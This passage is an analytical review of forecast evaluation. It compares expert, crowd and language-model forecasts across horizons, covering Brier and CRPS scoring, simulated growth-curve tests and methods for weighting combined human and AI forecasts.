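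In 1997, the same forecasters estimated the chance of nuclear war. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while non-specialists gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear weapon was used in combat, so the specialists scored better. Had a nuclear war broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-specialists. For rare catastrophes, a single event can reverse a ranking built up over decades.

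A record at 25 years may also not help anyone choose between forecasts at 100 years, where the two groups' average forecasts of nuclear war had almost converged, at 40% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues extended their accuracy curves to 50 and 100 years and projected that nuclear forecasts would still beat a constant forecast of 50%. That is very easy to do for rare events, because always forecasting the base rate scores far better than 50%.

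### Checking long-range AI forecasts before the answers arrive

No AI forecaster has yet been scored on live forecasts made several years ahead. ForecastBench's first three-year questions will resolve in July 2027, and the forecasts scored then will come from 2024 models. In the meantime, researchers can check whether a model's long-range forecasts are at least consistent with one another.

Some inconsistencies between forecasts guarantee a worse score. Suppose a forecaster gives two candidates a 60% chance each and exactly one of them must win. The two forecasts will average a Brier score of 0.26 whoever wins, while 50% for each would score 0.25. Long-range forecasts can be checked for similar inconsistencies across dates, because the chance that something happens by 2035 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2030.

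The size of the increase is also informative. If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance within 5 years implies 36% within 10 and 67% within 25. A forecaster who gives 20% at 5 years and only 25% at 10 must believe that the risk falls sharply, because those figures imply only about a 6% chance in the second 5 years if the event doesn't happen in the first. This might be reasonable, but the forecaster should be able to explain why.

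The people in Tetlock's study partly passed this test. Their 10- and 25-year forecasts differed by an average of 8 percentage points from what a constant risk would imply, and by 10 points from the sum of the 5-year risks. Most people who began at 10% or more raised their forecasts too little as the period lengthened. Tetlock and colleagues link consistency to accuracy because the nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk calculation. But the difference in consistency between specialists and non-specialists wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.31), so the link is weak.

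Language models already do well on simple versions of these checks. Prophet Arena tested whether a model's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 100%. It also tested whether the model gave a stricter outcome, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $220,000, a probability no higher than that of a looser one, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000. Every model scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on the first test and at least 0.90 on the second.

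Those scores are a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.996 on mutually exclusive outcomes, the highest of any model, and 0.987 on the second test. But its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst of all the models and worse than always forecasting 50%. GPT-4o scored lower on the second test, 0.930, but had a much better Brier score of 0.198. Forecasts of 2%, 4% and 10% over 5, 10 and 25 years are about as consistent as forecasts of 20%, 36% and 67%, even though they describe very different futures. Consistency checks can identify forecasts that need correcting, but they can't determine whether a person or a model should get more weight.

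### Expert, crowd and AI forecasts side by side

Another partial substitute is to record human and AI forecasts of the same events now and score them later. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that surveys experts about the state of American democracy, does this for questions with stated horizons in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The collection puts the experts' forecasts beside those of the Metaculus community and three companies that build AI forecasters: Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. It also publishes the AI systems' reasoning and keeps questions in the record after they resolve or Metaculus cancels them, so nobody can later remove the ones that were forecast badly.

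Until more of the questions resolve, the collection can show where people and AI disagree, and the published reasoning can suggest why. For example, an AI system might rely on a historical frequency that experts think no longer applies, or it might repeat the Metaculus forecast. Disagreement alone doesn't show who is right, and forecasters who agree may all have made the same mistake.

The forecasts were also made on different dates. Mantic made its forecasts on June 16, FutureSearch between July 7 and 27, and Preseen on July 8 and 21. The experts' deadline was July 27, and the Metaculus figures are from August 11, eight weeks after Mantic's. An eight-week difference matters little for an event decades away but could matter a lot for one that resolves in the autumn. A fair comparison would use the Metaculus forecast from the day each AI system made its own.

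Bright Line Watch publishes two versions of some expert forecasts, the median and a version adjusted for the experts' tendency to be too pessimistic. Anyone combining them with AI forecasts should choose one version before the outcomes are known. Otherwise they could pick whichever made the experts look better or worse.

The expert survey covered only six of the main events. If scores varied across questions as much as they did in the spring Metaculus round, the 95% interval for a six-question average would extend about 19 points either way on the head-to-head scale, far more than the Pros' lead of 1.25 points in that round. The events also all concern American politics, so one unexpected development could affect several answers at once. The AI systems and the Metaculus community have more questions in common, so comparisons between them will become informative sooner.

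## Simulations and growth curves: when more capable models forecast worse

Simulations let researchers score long-range forecasts without waiting years for the outcome. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used them to test whether more capable language models forecast better at every horizon. The more capable models do forecast better at short range, but they do worse at long range on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then crash.

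### Forecasts inside a strategy game

The first tests used ForecastBench-Sim, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues built inside the strategy game Freeciv. Computer-controlled civilizations build cities, discover technologies and fight one another. At turn 60, the software writes a report of about 300 lines, with a history of each civilization's statistics and a list of events. Forecasters read it and answer questions about seven later dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. The answers can't leak, because nobody has written about these games. Lee and colleagues also checked whether models could interpret the reports, and the nine they tested made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself.

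The numeric questions cover gold, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score. For each question, a model estimates the values that the outcome has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of staying below. Merrill and colleagues turned these five quantiles into a full distribution and scored it with the CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over every threshold.

They ranked 28 models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The models' scores ranged from 114 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 155 for Claude Opus 4.6. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which would be +1 if the more capable model always forecast better and −1 if it always forecast worse.

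The correlation fell from +0.67 at turn 90 to below zero by turn 210 and −0.42 at turn 270 (p = 0.025). In most records of real forecasts, a change in the mix of questions could explain such a reversal, but it can't here because the same questions recur at every horizon.

The type of quantity matters as much as the horizon, though. The number of technologies can't fall in this game, and more capable models still forecast it slightly better at turn 270 (correlation +0.22). The correlation was negative for the four quantities that often decline, but only gold's was significant on its own (−0.46). Gold is also the most volatile, falling by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases. For the other three together, the correlation at turn 270 is −0.26, which could be chance (p = 0.18).

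Several of the 28 models are near-duplicates, which could make the evidence look stronger than it is. But when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 releases, the correlation strengthened to −0.68. Among OpenAI's ten models, it was −0.80. A bigger concern is that the 330 numeric questions at each horizon come from only 11 games, and the confidence intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of models but not the choice of games.

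Lee and colleagues also used saved games to score "what if" questions. They switched a civilization's government to a republic, or gave it 500 gold, and told the models about the change. Knowing about it improved the forecasts of all nine models, but only a little. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without the change of government and 0.360 with it, far worse than always forecasting 50%. With a meaningless condition, it scored 0.165, so the conditional wording alone didn't cause the worse score.

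### How the top of the range runs away

One sample report shows why the horizon matters. A civilization called the Afghani had 104 gold at turn 30 and 279 at turn 60. If its gold keeps rising in a straight line, it will have about 450 at turn 90 and 1,500 at turn 270. If its gold keeps multiplying by 2.7 every 30 turns, it will have about 750 at turn 90 and 280,000 at turn 270. A forecaster who mistakes one pattern for the other is off by about 300 gold at the shortest horizon and almost 280,000 at the longest.

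More capable models are better at recognising accelerating growth. They put the bottom of their range about where weaker models do, but set the top higher to allow for continued growth. This makes their ranges wider, so their forecasts don't show the usual overconfidence of giving too narrow a range.

Raising the top of the forecast range is partly right. For the four quantities that often decline, an average of 39% of outcomes at turn 270 were above the models' 90th percentiles, when only 10% should have been. The more capable models came closer to 10%. But when growth did not continue, some of their 90th percentiles were far above the outcome, which hurt their CRPS because that score depends on the distance between forecast and outcome.

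The penalty on a 90% value is 0.9 points per unit if the outcome is higher and 0.1 if it is lower. If the outcome is 1,000 gold, a 90% value of 500 gets a penalty of 450 points, while one of 280,000 gets 27,900, even at the lower rate. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most the outcome itself, but one that is too high can miss by any amount, so a single forecast that is far too high can outweigh many small improvements.

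### Fast growth or crashes?

To find out whether growth or crashes cause the problem, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. Each infected person at first infected 1.5 to 4 others, and an intervention later cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The researchers gave the models 60 days of rising, unlabeled case numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, they used series that grew in a straight line and had similar crashes.

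The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 for the epidemics and +0.61 for the straight-line series. It was +0.70 in another version of the control, where the series fell permanently instead of recovering, so crashes alone don't make more capable models forecast worse.

The researchers didn't test accelerating growth that never breaks, arguing that it would add little because the failure seems to need both acceleration and a break. The omission is important for anyone setting weights, because if growth continues, a high upper range is an advantage and the more capable models might forecast much better than the others. The simulated epidemics can't show this, because an epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect even without an intervention. The experiment measures what happens when growth breaks, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely a break is.

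Merrill and colleagues also varied capability directly, using two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. They tested each size before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Each model continued each of 100 series of numbers ten times. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts 210 days ahead, where lower is better. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

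| Llama 3.1 model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight-line growth without crashes, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, before | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | 36 quadrillion | 5.4 |

Size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was worst, though there was no clear effect at 16 days ahead. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the typical forecast but raised the error at least tenfold in 41% of the series. In the larger model, that share was 63%, and the typical forecast also got much worse. Post-training includes several steps, such as learning to follow instructions and learning from human ratings, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

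No simulated population had more than a million people, so the largest errors come from forecasts that exceeded the population. The models received only unlabelled numbers, from which they couldn't have inferred this limit. When a model forecasts a real epidemic, capping its answers at the population size would remove the most extreme errors.

### Why the Brier score can improve while the CRPS gets worse

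Suppose a town will have 1,200 cases of a disease next month, and two models forecast the number.

| Forecast | 800 cases | 1,200 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model B | 20% | 50% | 30% |

A gives a 50% chance of more than 1,000 cases, and B gives 80%. There are more than 1,000, so B has the better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.25. But the CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every threshold. B is better at the 400 thresholds between 800 and 1,200. At the 8,800 thresholds between 1,200 and 10,000, A correctly gives no chance of a higher number, while B gives 30% and has a Brier score of 0.09 at each. The CRPS is 100 for A and 808 for B.

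Merrill and colleagues found the same disagreement in the game worlds. They used each model's five quantiles to calculate the probability that the outcome would be above the median for that quantity and date. For the four quantities that often decline, capability had a correlation of +0.50 with accuracy on these yes-or-no forecasts and −0.51 with accuracy on the CRPS, even though both scores came from the same answers.

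They recommend that benchmarks use the CRPS or test thresholds in the upper part of the range. Those thresholds would need to be very high. On historical measles data, the more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, which ranged from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. These models did worse at levels that few or no real outbreaks reached.

This limits what we can conclude from the ForecastBench results. A system that matches superforecasters on whether a figure will be higher next month may still give a poor upper range for the same figure in three years. Scores on yes-or-no questions can also improve and still be poor. In the game worlds, the nine models averaged 0.264 at turn 270, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. On real market questions, greater capability may stop helping. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found that four Claude models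 all scored about 0.19, with Opus 4.6 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1.

The scale used for scoring can also change which forecast scores better. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* points out that large outbreaks dominate an average of CRPS scores. It proposes transforming forecasts and outcomes before scoring, for example by taking logarithms, which makes the score depend on proportional errors. On a log scale, B's score in the example is about twice A's instead of eight times. If B's highest value were 3,000 instead of 10,000, B would still score worse than A in ordinary units (178 to 100), but slightly better on the log scale.

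Merrill and colleagues argue against correcting for this sensitivity, because large overshoots are the failure they are studying. That makes sense for a hospital that has to plan for a number of patients. Someone who wants to know whether a quantity will double or quadruple has more reason to use the log scale, where an extreme overshoot counts for less.

### Real outbreaks, house prices and hyperinflation

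The effect also appeared in real data. For COVID-19 cases in 60 country series, the correlation was −0.49. House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas and 12 episodes of hyperinflation showed the same pattern, but those samples are too small to measure the size of the effect. Influenza didn't show it. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends were known to have broken, so these three sets of data show that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

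Measles is a fairer test because the data include every suitable US state and season from 1928 to 1962, whether or not the outbreak was severe. Across 1,339 series, the correlation was −0.40 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. It depends on which models are included, and shrinks to about −0.2 without the three from the French company Mistral.

Merrill and colleagues warn that models will overshoot in routine seasons, but most measles forecasts at 16 weeks were too low. On average, 79% of outcomes were above the models' 90th percentiles. The worst average scores must therefore come from a minority of very large overshoots. Three models had an average CRPS of more than 100,000 cases, while some of the best had about 400. Models can therefore appear to underestimate or overestimate outbreaks, depending on whether one looks at typical forecasts or average scores.

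Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the effect for COVID-19, perhaps partly because their training data covered the course of the pandemic. It weakened the effect for measles, house prices and the simulated epidemics, but didn't help with hyperinflation, where an explicit hint about a change of regime made calibration worse. The hyperinflation errors didn't come from a lack of historical knowledge. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening in each country at the time, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. Models sometimes even mentioned a possible break while reasoning about a forecast, then dismissed it.

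One possible explanation is that the written reasoning comes too late to change the forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small programs to read a forecasting model's internal activity. These readings were better calibrated than the model's stated forecasts, which were largely settled before the written reasoning began. The researchers weren't trying to explain growth curves, so applying their findings to hyperinflation is only a guess.

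### Would people do better?

Merrill and colleagues compared models only with one another. Lee and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten members of the public answered 24 questions about two game worlds. The group's average forecast scored 0.154, no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers (0.152). The pilot also can't show whether people make runaway forecasts, because participants divided their probability among five fixed ranges, with an upper limit of 2,000 for gold.

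Studies of COVID-19 forecasting give some indirect evidence. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) compared a small crowd with a statistical model that assumed the latest growth rate would continue. Compared with a combination of other teams' models, the crowd's error on case numbers two weeks ahead was 11% lower, while the trend model's was 40% higher. The crowd did well largely because it avoided very large errors. But it was worse than the combined models at forecasting deaths, and no forecast went beyond four weeks.

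In the summer of 2021, human forecasters, like computer models, missed the turn in British COVID-19 cases and forecast too high a peak (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*). Over the whole period, the crowd and the combined models were about equally accurate, although the comparison changed with details such as whether the score used a log scale.

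*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found a related bias in forecasts of simulated data series. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro overestimated how long temporary changes would last when forecasting five steps ahead, but not one step ahead. Earlier experiments had found the same bias in people. The models also had more information about how the series worked in the one-step test, so the horizon may not be the only cause of the difference. If people and models both extend trends too far, averaging their forecasts will help less.

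### Reasoning, search and newer models

Most of the tests on epidemics, prices and other data series used the lowest reasoning setting, but more reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the game worlds, 11 models reasoned before answering, and the correlation among them was −0.56 at turn 270, compared with −0.42 for the full group. Merrill and colleagues also repeated some of the measles tests with extended reasoning for three strong models. The scores hardly changed at 16 and 20 weeks, although GPT-5.1 improved by roughly a tenth or more at 8 and 12 weeks.

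Search could make a larger difference. The models were given only the report or the series, while a deployed forecaster could look up vaccination plans, interest rates or the usual length of an outbreak. Newer models are also more capable than any in the study. The effect showed no sign of weakening among the most capable models tested, but that doesn't establish how current systems would perform.

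*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) found the opposite trend on 1,000 numeric questions drawn from news articles. Models could search a collection of earlier articles and had to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, captured 79% of the answers, so its ranges were too narrow. Extra reasoning usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5's share of answers captured from 65% to 73%.

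These results don't contradict the growth-curve findings, because the test used a log scale, its questions resolved within about a year, and few of them involved accelerating growth. Some questions were closer to recall than forecasting, such as how many deaths officials would have confirmed by October 2025 from an air crash that June. QuantSightBench shows that greater capability doesn't generally make numeric forecasts worse. But coverage fell as the answers got larger, from over 80% for most models on answers between 1 and 10 to under 65% for most on answers above 100,000.

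### Weighting the middle and the top differently

A forecaster's score on yes-or-no questions is therefore a poor guide to how much weight to give its estimates of how high a fast-growing quantity could go. A newer model may deserve more weight on whether case numbers will pass 1,000, but less on how high they could go. The study had no human forecasters, so it can't be used to set either weight. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy differs between models, and a model that does worse than its predecessor could still be better than people.

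How forecasts are combined can matter more than the exact weight each one gets. Suppose a person's 90% value for the Afghani treasury is 2,000 gold and a model's is 280,000. Even with only 5% of the weight on the model, the average is 15,900, nearly eight times the person's figure. Averaging the logarithms with the same weights gives about 2,560. With three or more forecasters, using the median would also keep a single extreme value from determining the result.

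Another approach is to have a person or a model separately estimate the chance that growth will stop before the date in question, based on how long similar booms have lasted. The combined forecast can then assign that probability to outcomes in which growth stops and the rest to continued growth. This makes the disputed assumption explicit, so forecasters can debate whether the chance of a stop is 20% or 60% instead of whether the top of the range should be 2,000 or 280,000.

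## Studies that combine human and AI forecasts

A language model can be much less accurate than an existing forecast and still improve it. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. The existing forecast was a market price for 2,941 questions and a crowd's probability for 1,513. For the other 520, which were about data series, it was an average of statistical models, so about a tenth of the questions involved no human forecast.

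Four fairly small open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, answered every question. Their prompts included the question, the date and the resolution rules, but not the existing forecast, and the models couldn't search. The combining method then worked through the questions in date order, at each step using only outcomes known by that date to fit weights for the four models and the existing forecast. It fitted separate weights for each source of questions, relying more on the overall weights where a source had little history, and recalibrated the combined forecast.

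Recalibration alone can improve a market price or crowd forecast, so the comparison is with a recalibrated version of that forecast. This separates the gain from recalibration from any gain from the models.

| Forecast | Brier score | Error compared with the existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 | 24.94% higher |
| Best combination of models alone | 0.0873 | 15.3% higher |
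| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 | – |
| Combined, same weights for every source | 0.0743 | 1.9% lower |
| Combined, separate weights for each source | 0.0732 | 3.35% lower |

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 1.8% to 4.9%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. But it is small: 0.0025 in absolute terms, about the gain from averaging two equally accurate forecasters who typically differ by 10 percentage points. More than half of it came from weights that ignored the source. Separate weights for each source added 0.0011, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0019. Tiwari and colleagues had decided in advance that a gain below 0.001 would be too small to matter in practice, and the interval includes such gains, so the case for separate weights is weaker than the case for combining.

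### Where the models helped

The size of the gain depended heavily on the forecast that the models were added to.

| Source | Questions | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.6% | −0.2% to 1.4% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 5.1% | 3.2% to 6.9% |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 7.5% |
| INFER, a crowd forecasting site | 601 | 6.7% | 3.9% to 9.4% |
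| FRED, US economic data | 214 | 4.7% | 1.8% to 7.6% |
| ACLED, armed conflict data | 72 | 3.8% | −0.4% to 8.0% |
| Wikipedia | 61 | 3.1% | −0.8% to 7.0% |
| DBnomics, weather data | 78 | 0.1% | −0.3% to 0.5% |
| Yahoo Finance, share prices | 95 | 0.1% | −0.1% to 0.4% |

The models added almost nothing to prices on Polymarket, where people bet real money, but they helped on Manifold, where people bet play money. Results also varied by data series. The existing forecast for share prices scored 0.242, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and the models did no better because short-term price moves are close to unpredictable. The models did improve on the statistical forecast for US economic data, so a single weight for all data series would not reflect this difference.

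Participation explains some of the variation. Tiwari and colleagues split the market and crowd questions within each source into quarters by trading volume or number of participants. The four models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter with the least participation, 0.15 and 0.08 in the next two, and 0.03 in the busiest. In a separate check on later questions, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 0.0020 to 0.0001.

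This fits the idea that models beat new Kalshi markets and lose to older ones partly because few people trade in a market early on. But participants weren't randomly assigned to questions, and popular questions may differ in other ways, such as getting more news coverage. The pattern supports giving a model more weight relative to the market price when only a few traders set that price, though it doesn't prove that the number of traders causes the difference.

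A model's stated confidence did not help in deciding when to trust it. Tiwari and colleagues paired questions on which a model beat the existing forecast with questions on which it lost. Stated confidence was higher for the win than for the loss in only 46% to 50% of pairs, depending on the model, which is no better than chance. An estimate based on past results identified the win in 68% of pairs.

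The main result still needs confirmation. Tiwari and colleagues held out 1,173 later questions, starting on February 26, 2026, and the combination improved the score on these by 0.0023. That is close to the original gain, but the interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) includes zero. They estimate that a reliable test would need about 1,800 separate events, and the held-out questions covered 947.

All the forecasts were backtests, although each model's training data ended at least a month before the date of the forecast. The models were far weaker than the AI forecasters that now compete with superforecasters. Stronger models with search might find more information that the market has missed, or they might find the same news as the traders and add less.

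### A stronger model with search

Alur and colleagues' system allows a partial check because it can search for news. They tested it on 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. The market price had a Brier score of 0.1106, and the AI's score was about 14% worse, at 0.1258. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, beat both.

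If a third is the best weight, the Bates–Granger formula implies that the two sets of errors had a correlation of about 0.8. The combination would then score roughly 0.106, about 5% better than the market, compared with a gain of 0.6% on Polymarket in the other study. Search is a plausible reason for the larger gain, and the markets may also have been thinner. Alur and colleagues describe them as liquid, but their cutoff was 5,000 contracts, which is not much money if each contract pays out a dollar.

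Leaked outcomes could also have raised the AI's weight, because this too was a backtest. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the search results contained information from after the forecast date. On markets that were still open, where no outcome could leak, the system was competitive with the market price, but the sample was modest.

The result was different on the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, where adding the market price to the AI's forecast brought no improvement. The reason may be that the AI already had the price. Alur and colleagues tested the effect of showing it on those questions:

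| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model without search, shown the price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, not shown the price | 0.085 |
| Model with search, shown the price | 0.075 |

The system's main score on these questions matches the last row. Search matters for combining because the model, when it couldn't search, made the market price less accurate by adjusting it. When it could search, its own forecasts were more accurate than the price before it had seen the price, even though Alur and colleagues had blocked the largest prediction markets from its search results.

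### Should the model see the human forecast?

Showing a model the existing forecast makes its own answer more accurate but leaves less to gain from combining the two. Tiwari and colleagues measured both effects by asking their models every question a second time with the existing forecast in the prompt.

| | Not shown | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Models' Brier score | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| Correlation with the existing forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
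| Average gap from the existing forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Possible gain from combining | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |
| Weight on the models | 0.13 | 0.06 |

When the models saw the forecast, the gain from combining fell by half, probably because they moved toward that number and added less than they otherwise would have. The first row doesn't show this loss, so a reader who looked only at that row would conclude that the models should see the forecast.

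*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) compared the median forecast of 12 language models with the median forecast of 925 people on 31 questions. The two were about equally accurate, although the test could have missed a fairly large difference. In a second experiment, two models were given the human median and revised their forecasts. The revised forecasts were more accurate than the originals, but averaging the human and model forecasts was more accurate still.

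It is therefore safer to collect the human and AI forecasts separately and choose the weights afterwards. If the model must give the final answer, with no later averaging, its prompt should include the market price or crowd forecast.

### People working with models

A study can combine finished human and machine forecasts, or let people and machines influence each other before they answer. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, did both. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from the competition in which 1,085 people forecast 398 real events over eight months. Users could consult machine forecasts while forming their own. The system then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to forecasters with better records, and corrected for overconfidence.

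The hybrid system was more accurate than a baseline of people without machine models. But the people in the hybrid group had seen machine forecasts, and the system also averaged those forecasts in, so the overall comparison can't separate the effect of showing people the forecasts from the effect of averaging them in. The competition also predates the use of language models as forecasters. Its machine forecasts came from statistical models, which do best with a long data series, so the weights don't show how much to trust a current AI on a one-off political event.

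*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, tested only assistance. In it, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could ask a language model for advice throughout. The researchers instructed one version of the model to reason like a superforecaster. They made another deliberately bad, so that it was overconfident and neglected historical frequencies. People with either assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group.

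Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. Perhaps even flawed advice brought up considerations that people had missed, or discussing the question made them think longer. One unusual question strongly affected the comparison. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The experiment had 991 participants, enough to estimate fairly well how people did on these six questions, but six questions are too few to show how much an assistant would help on others.

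Participants in the experiment decided for themselves how far to follow the AI's advice, so the results don't show how much weight an AI forecast should get. Their answers may also already include the model's forecast, so averaging the two can count it twice. A person who started at 40%, consulted a model that said 70% and settled on 55% has already given the model half the weight. Averaging that 55% with the model's 70% gives 62.5%, which raises the model's share to three quarters. It would be better to record each person's forecast both before and after they consult the model.

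### When adding a person makes the forecast worse

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found no benefit from adding human judgement to the best model. Twenty language models, 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors ranked 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much they would raise. All of them used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words and finished while the campaigns were still open, so neither different information nor leaked outcomes can explain the results.

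The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a 0.74 correlation with the real one. The best investor's ranking reached 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking reached 0.19. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini's alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a person who reviews a stronger model's output adds mostly noise.

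The reported correlations suggest that the combination would not have noticeably beaten Gemini even if it had given the investor less than equal weight. The drop to 0.67 implies that the two rankings had a correlation of roughly 0.58 with each other. At that level of agreement, the best weight on the investor is only about 5%, and the combined ranking is no better than Gemini's to two decimal places. If that correlation had been only 0.2, a plain average would have reached about 0.77 and beaten Gemini. The investor's ranking did not help because it was both less accurate than Gemini's and too similar to it.

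The study is less convincing evidence for always using the best model alone, because Csaszar and colleagues identified that model after seeing the results. With 20 models and 30 projects, some of Gemini's lead is probably luck, and its advantage over the best investor was uncertain (p = 0.063). When they repeated the test with 26 other projects and no human forecasters, the models' rankings in the two tests correlated at only about 0.54. Someone choosing beforehand might have picked a Claude model, and those did well on general benchmarks but finished near the bottom of the AI field. Averaging forecasts protects against that mistake, but comparing the average with the eventual winner doesn't account for this benefit.

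The value of the human forecasts also depended on the goal. The managers' overall ranking was poor, but their top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that did best, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. One project raised $481,926 and another $10, so spotting the few big successes mattered more to a funder than ordering the rest correctly. Anyone combining forecasts to find big successes should base the weights on how well each source finds them, not on how well it ranks projects overall.

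### Shared errors and shrinking gains

Adding more AI forecasts may help less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models seemed to remember. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between people's errors was usually 0.1 to 0.3.

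Averaging three equally accurate forecasters reduces the Brier score by about 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 53% if the correlation is 0.2. A panel of three models is therefore closer to one independent forecaster than to three, and giving each model the weight of an independent person would overstate how much information they add.

The contrast with people is probably overstated, though. Outcomes that nobody could foresee raise the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, and the figures for people don't come from the same questions. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The models were old and couldn't search for information, so current systems that find different news may make less similar errors.

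Forecasters who consult AI models could come to share the models' errors. Spiro tested for this using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the forecasts the models later produced, but they also moved toward the actual outcomes. After adjusting for that, Spiro found no significant influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Many more forecasters also use AI now than in early 2023.

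Better models may also add less to a human crowd. More accurate language models agree more closely with human crowds, according to Peng and colleagues' summary of Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber (2026). Peng and colleagues also describe a study by Aitchison and colleagues (2026), which found that leading models' forecasts are often highly correlated and that a somewhat weaker but different model can contribute more to a group.

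Two forecasters can agree without sharing mistakes, since two perfect forecasters would always agree. But agreement limits the gain from combining forecasts, and a model's best weight can rise while that gain falls. Suppose again that the average squared mistake about the true probabilities is 0.01 for a crowd and 0.04 for an old model, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The model's best weight is 20%, and adding it improves the crowd's Brier score by 0.002. A new model is as accurate as the crowd, but its mistakes have a correlation of 0.8 with the crowd's. Its best weight is 50%, yet adding it improves the score by only 0.001.

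A falling gain from combining forecasts is therefore no reason to give the model less weight, but someone paying for both forecasts should consider whether the second is worth its price. A forecaster with different information may be worth more than a more accurate one who reads the same news.

### What the studies tested about horizon

None of these studies estimated how much weight an AI forecast should get relative to a human one at different horizons. Tiwari and colleagues included horizon in a regression, but only as a control when they tested whether the models added less in busier markets and larger crowds. The link between participation and the models' contribution remained after they included this control (p of about 0.001). They report no coefficient for horizon, so we can't tell the direction or size of any effect it had.

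They also tried more flexible ways of combining the forecasts, all of which used horizon as an input. In some, horizon could only raise or lower the final probability. Two could in effect change the models' weight as the horizon changed. One was a set of decision trees, and the other set weights using past questions that were similar in horizon and five other respects. These two scored 0.0730 and 0.0732, not detectably better than the 0.0732 from weights based only on the source. This is weak evidence against a large effect of horizon within the range of the data, but it isn't a test of horizon alone because the methods also used several other inputs.

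Alur and colleagues forecast each market on five dates, but their weight of about a third covers all five together. Fitting a separate weight for each date could show, at short range, whether the AI deserves more influence early in a market's life, as the *TimeSeek* results suggest. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the extra weight on recent forecasts depended on how long ago they were made, not on how far ahead the predicted events were.

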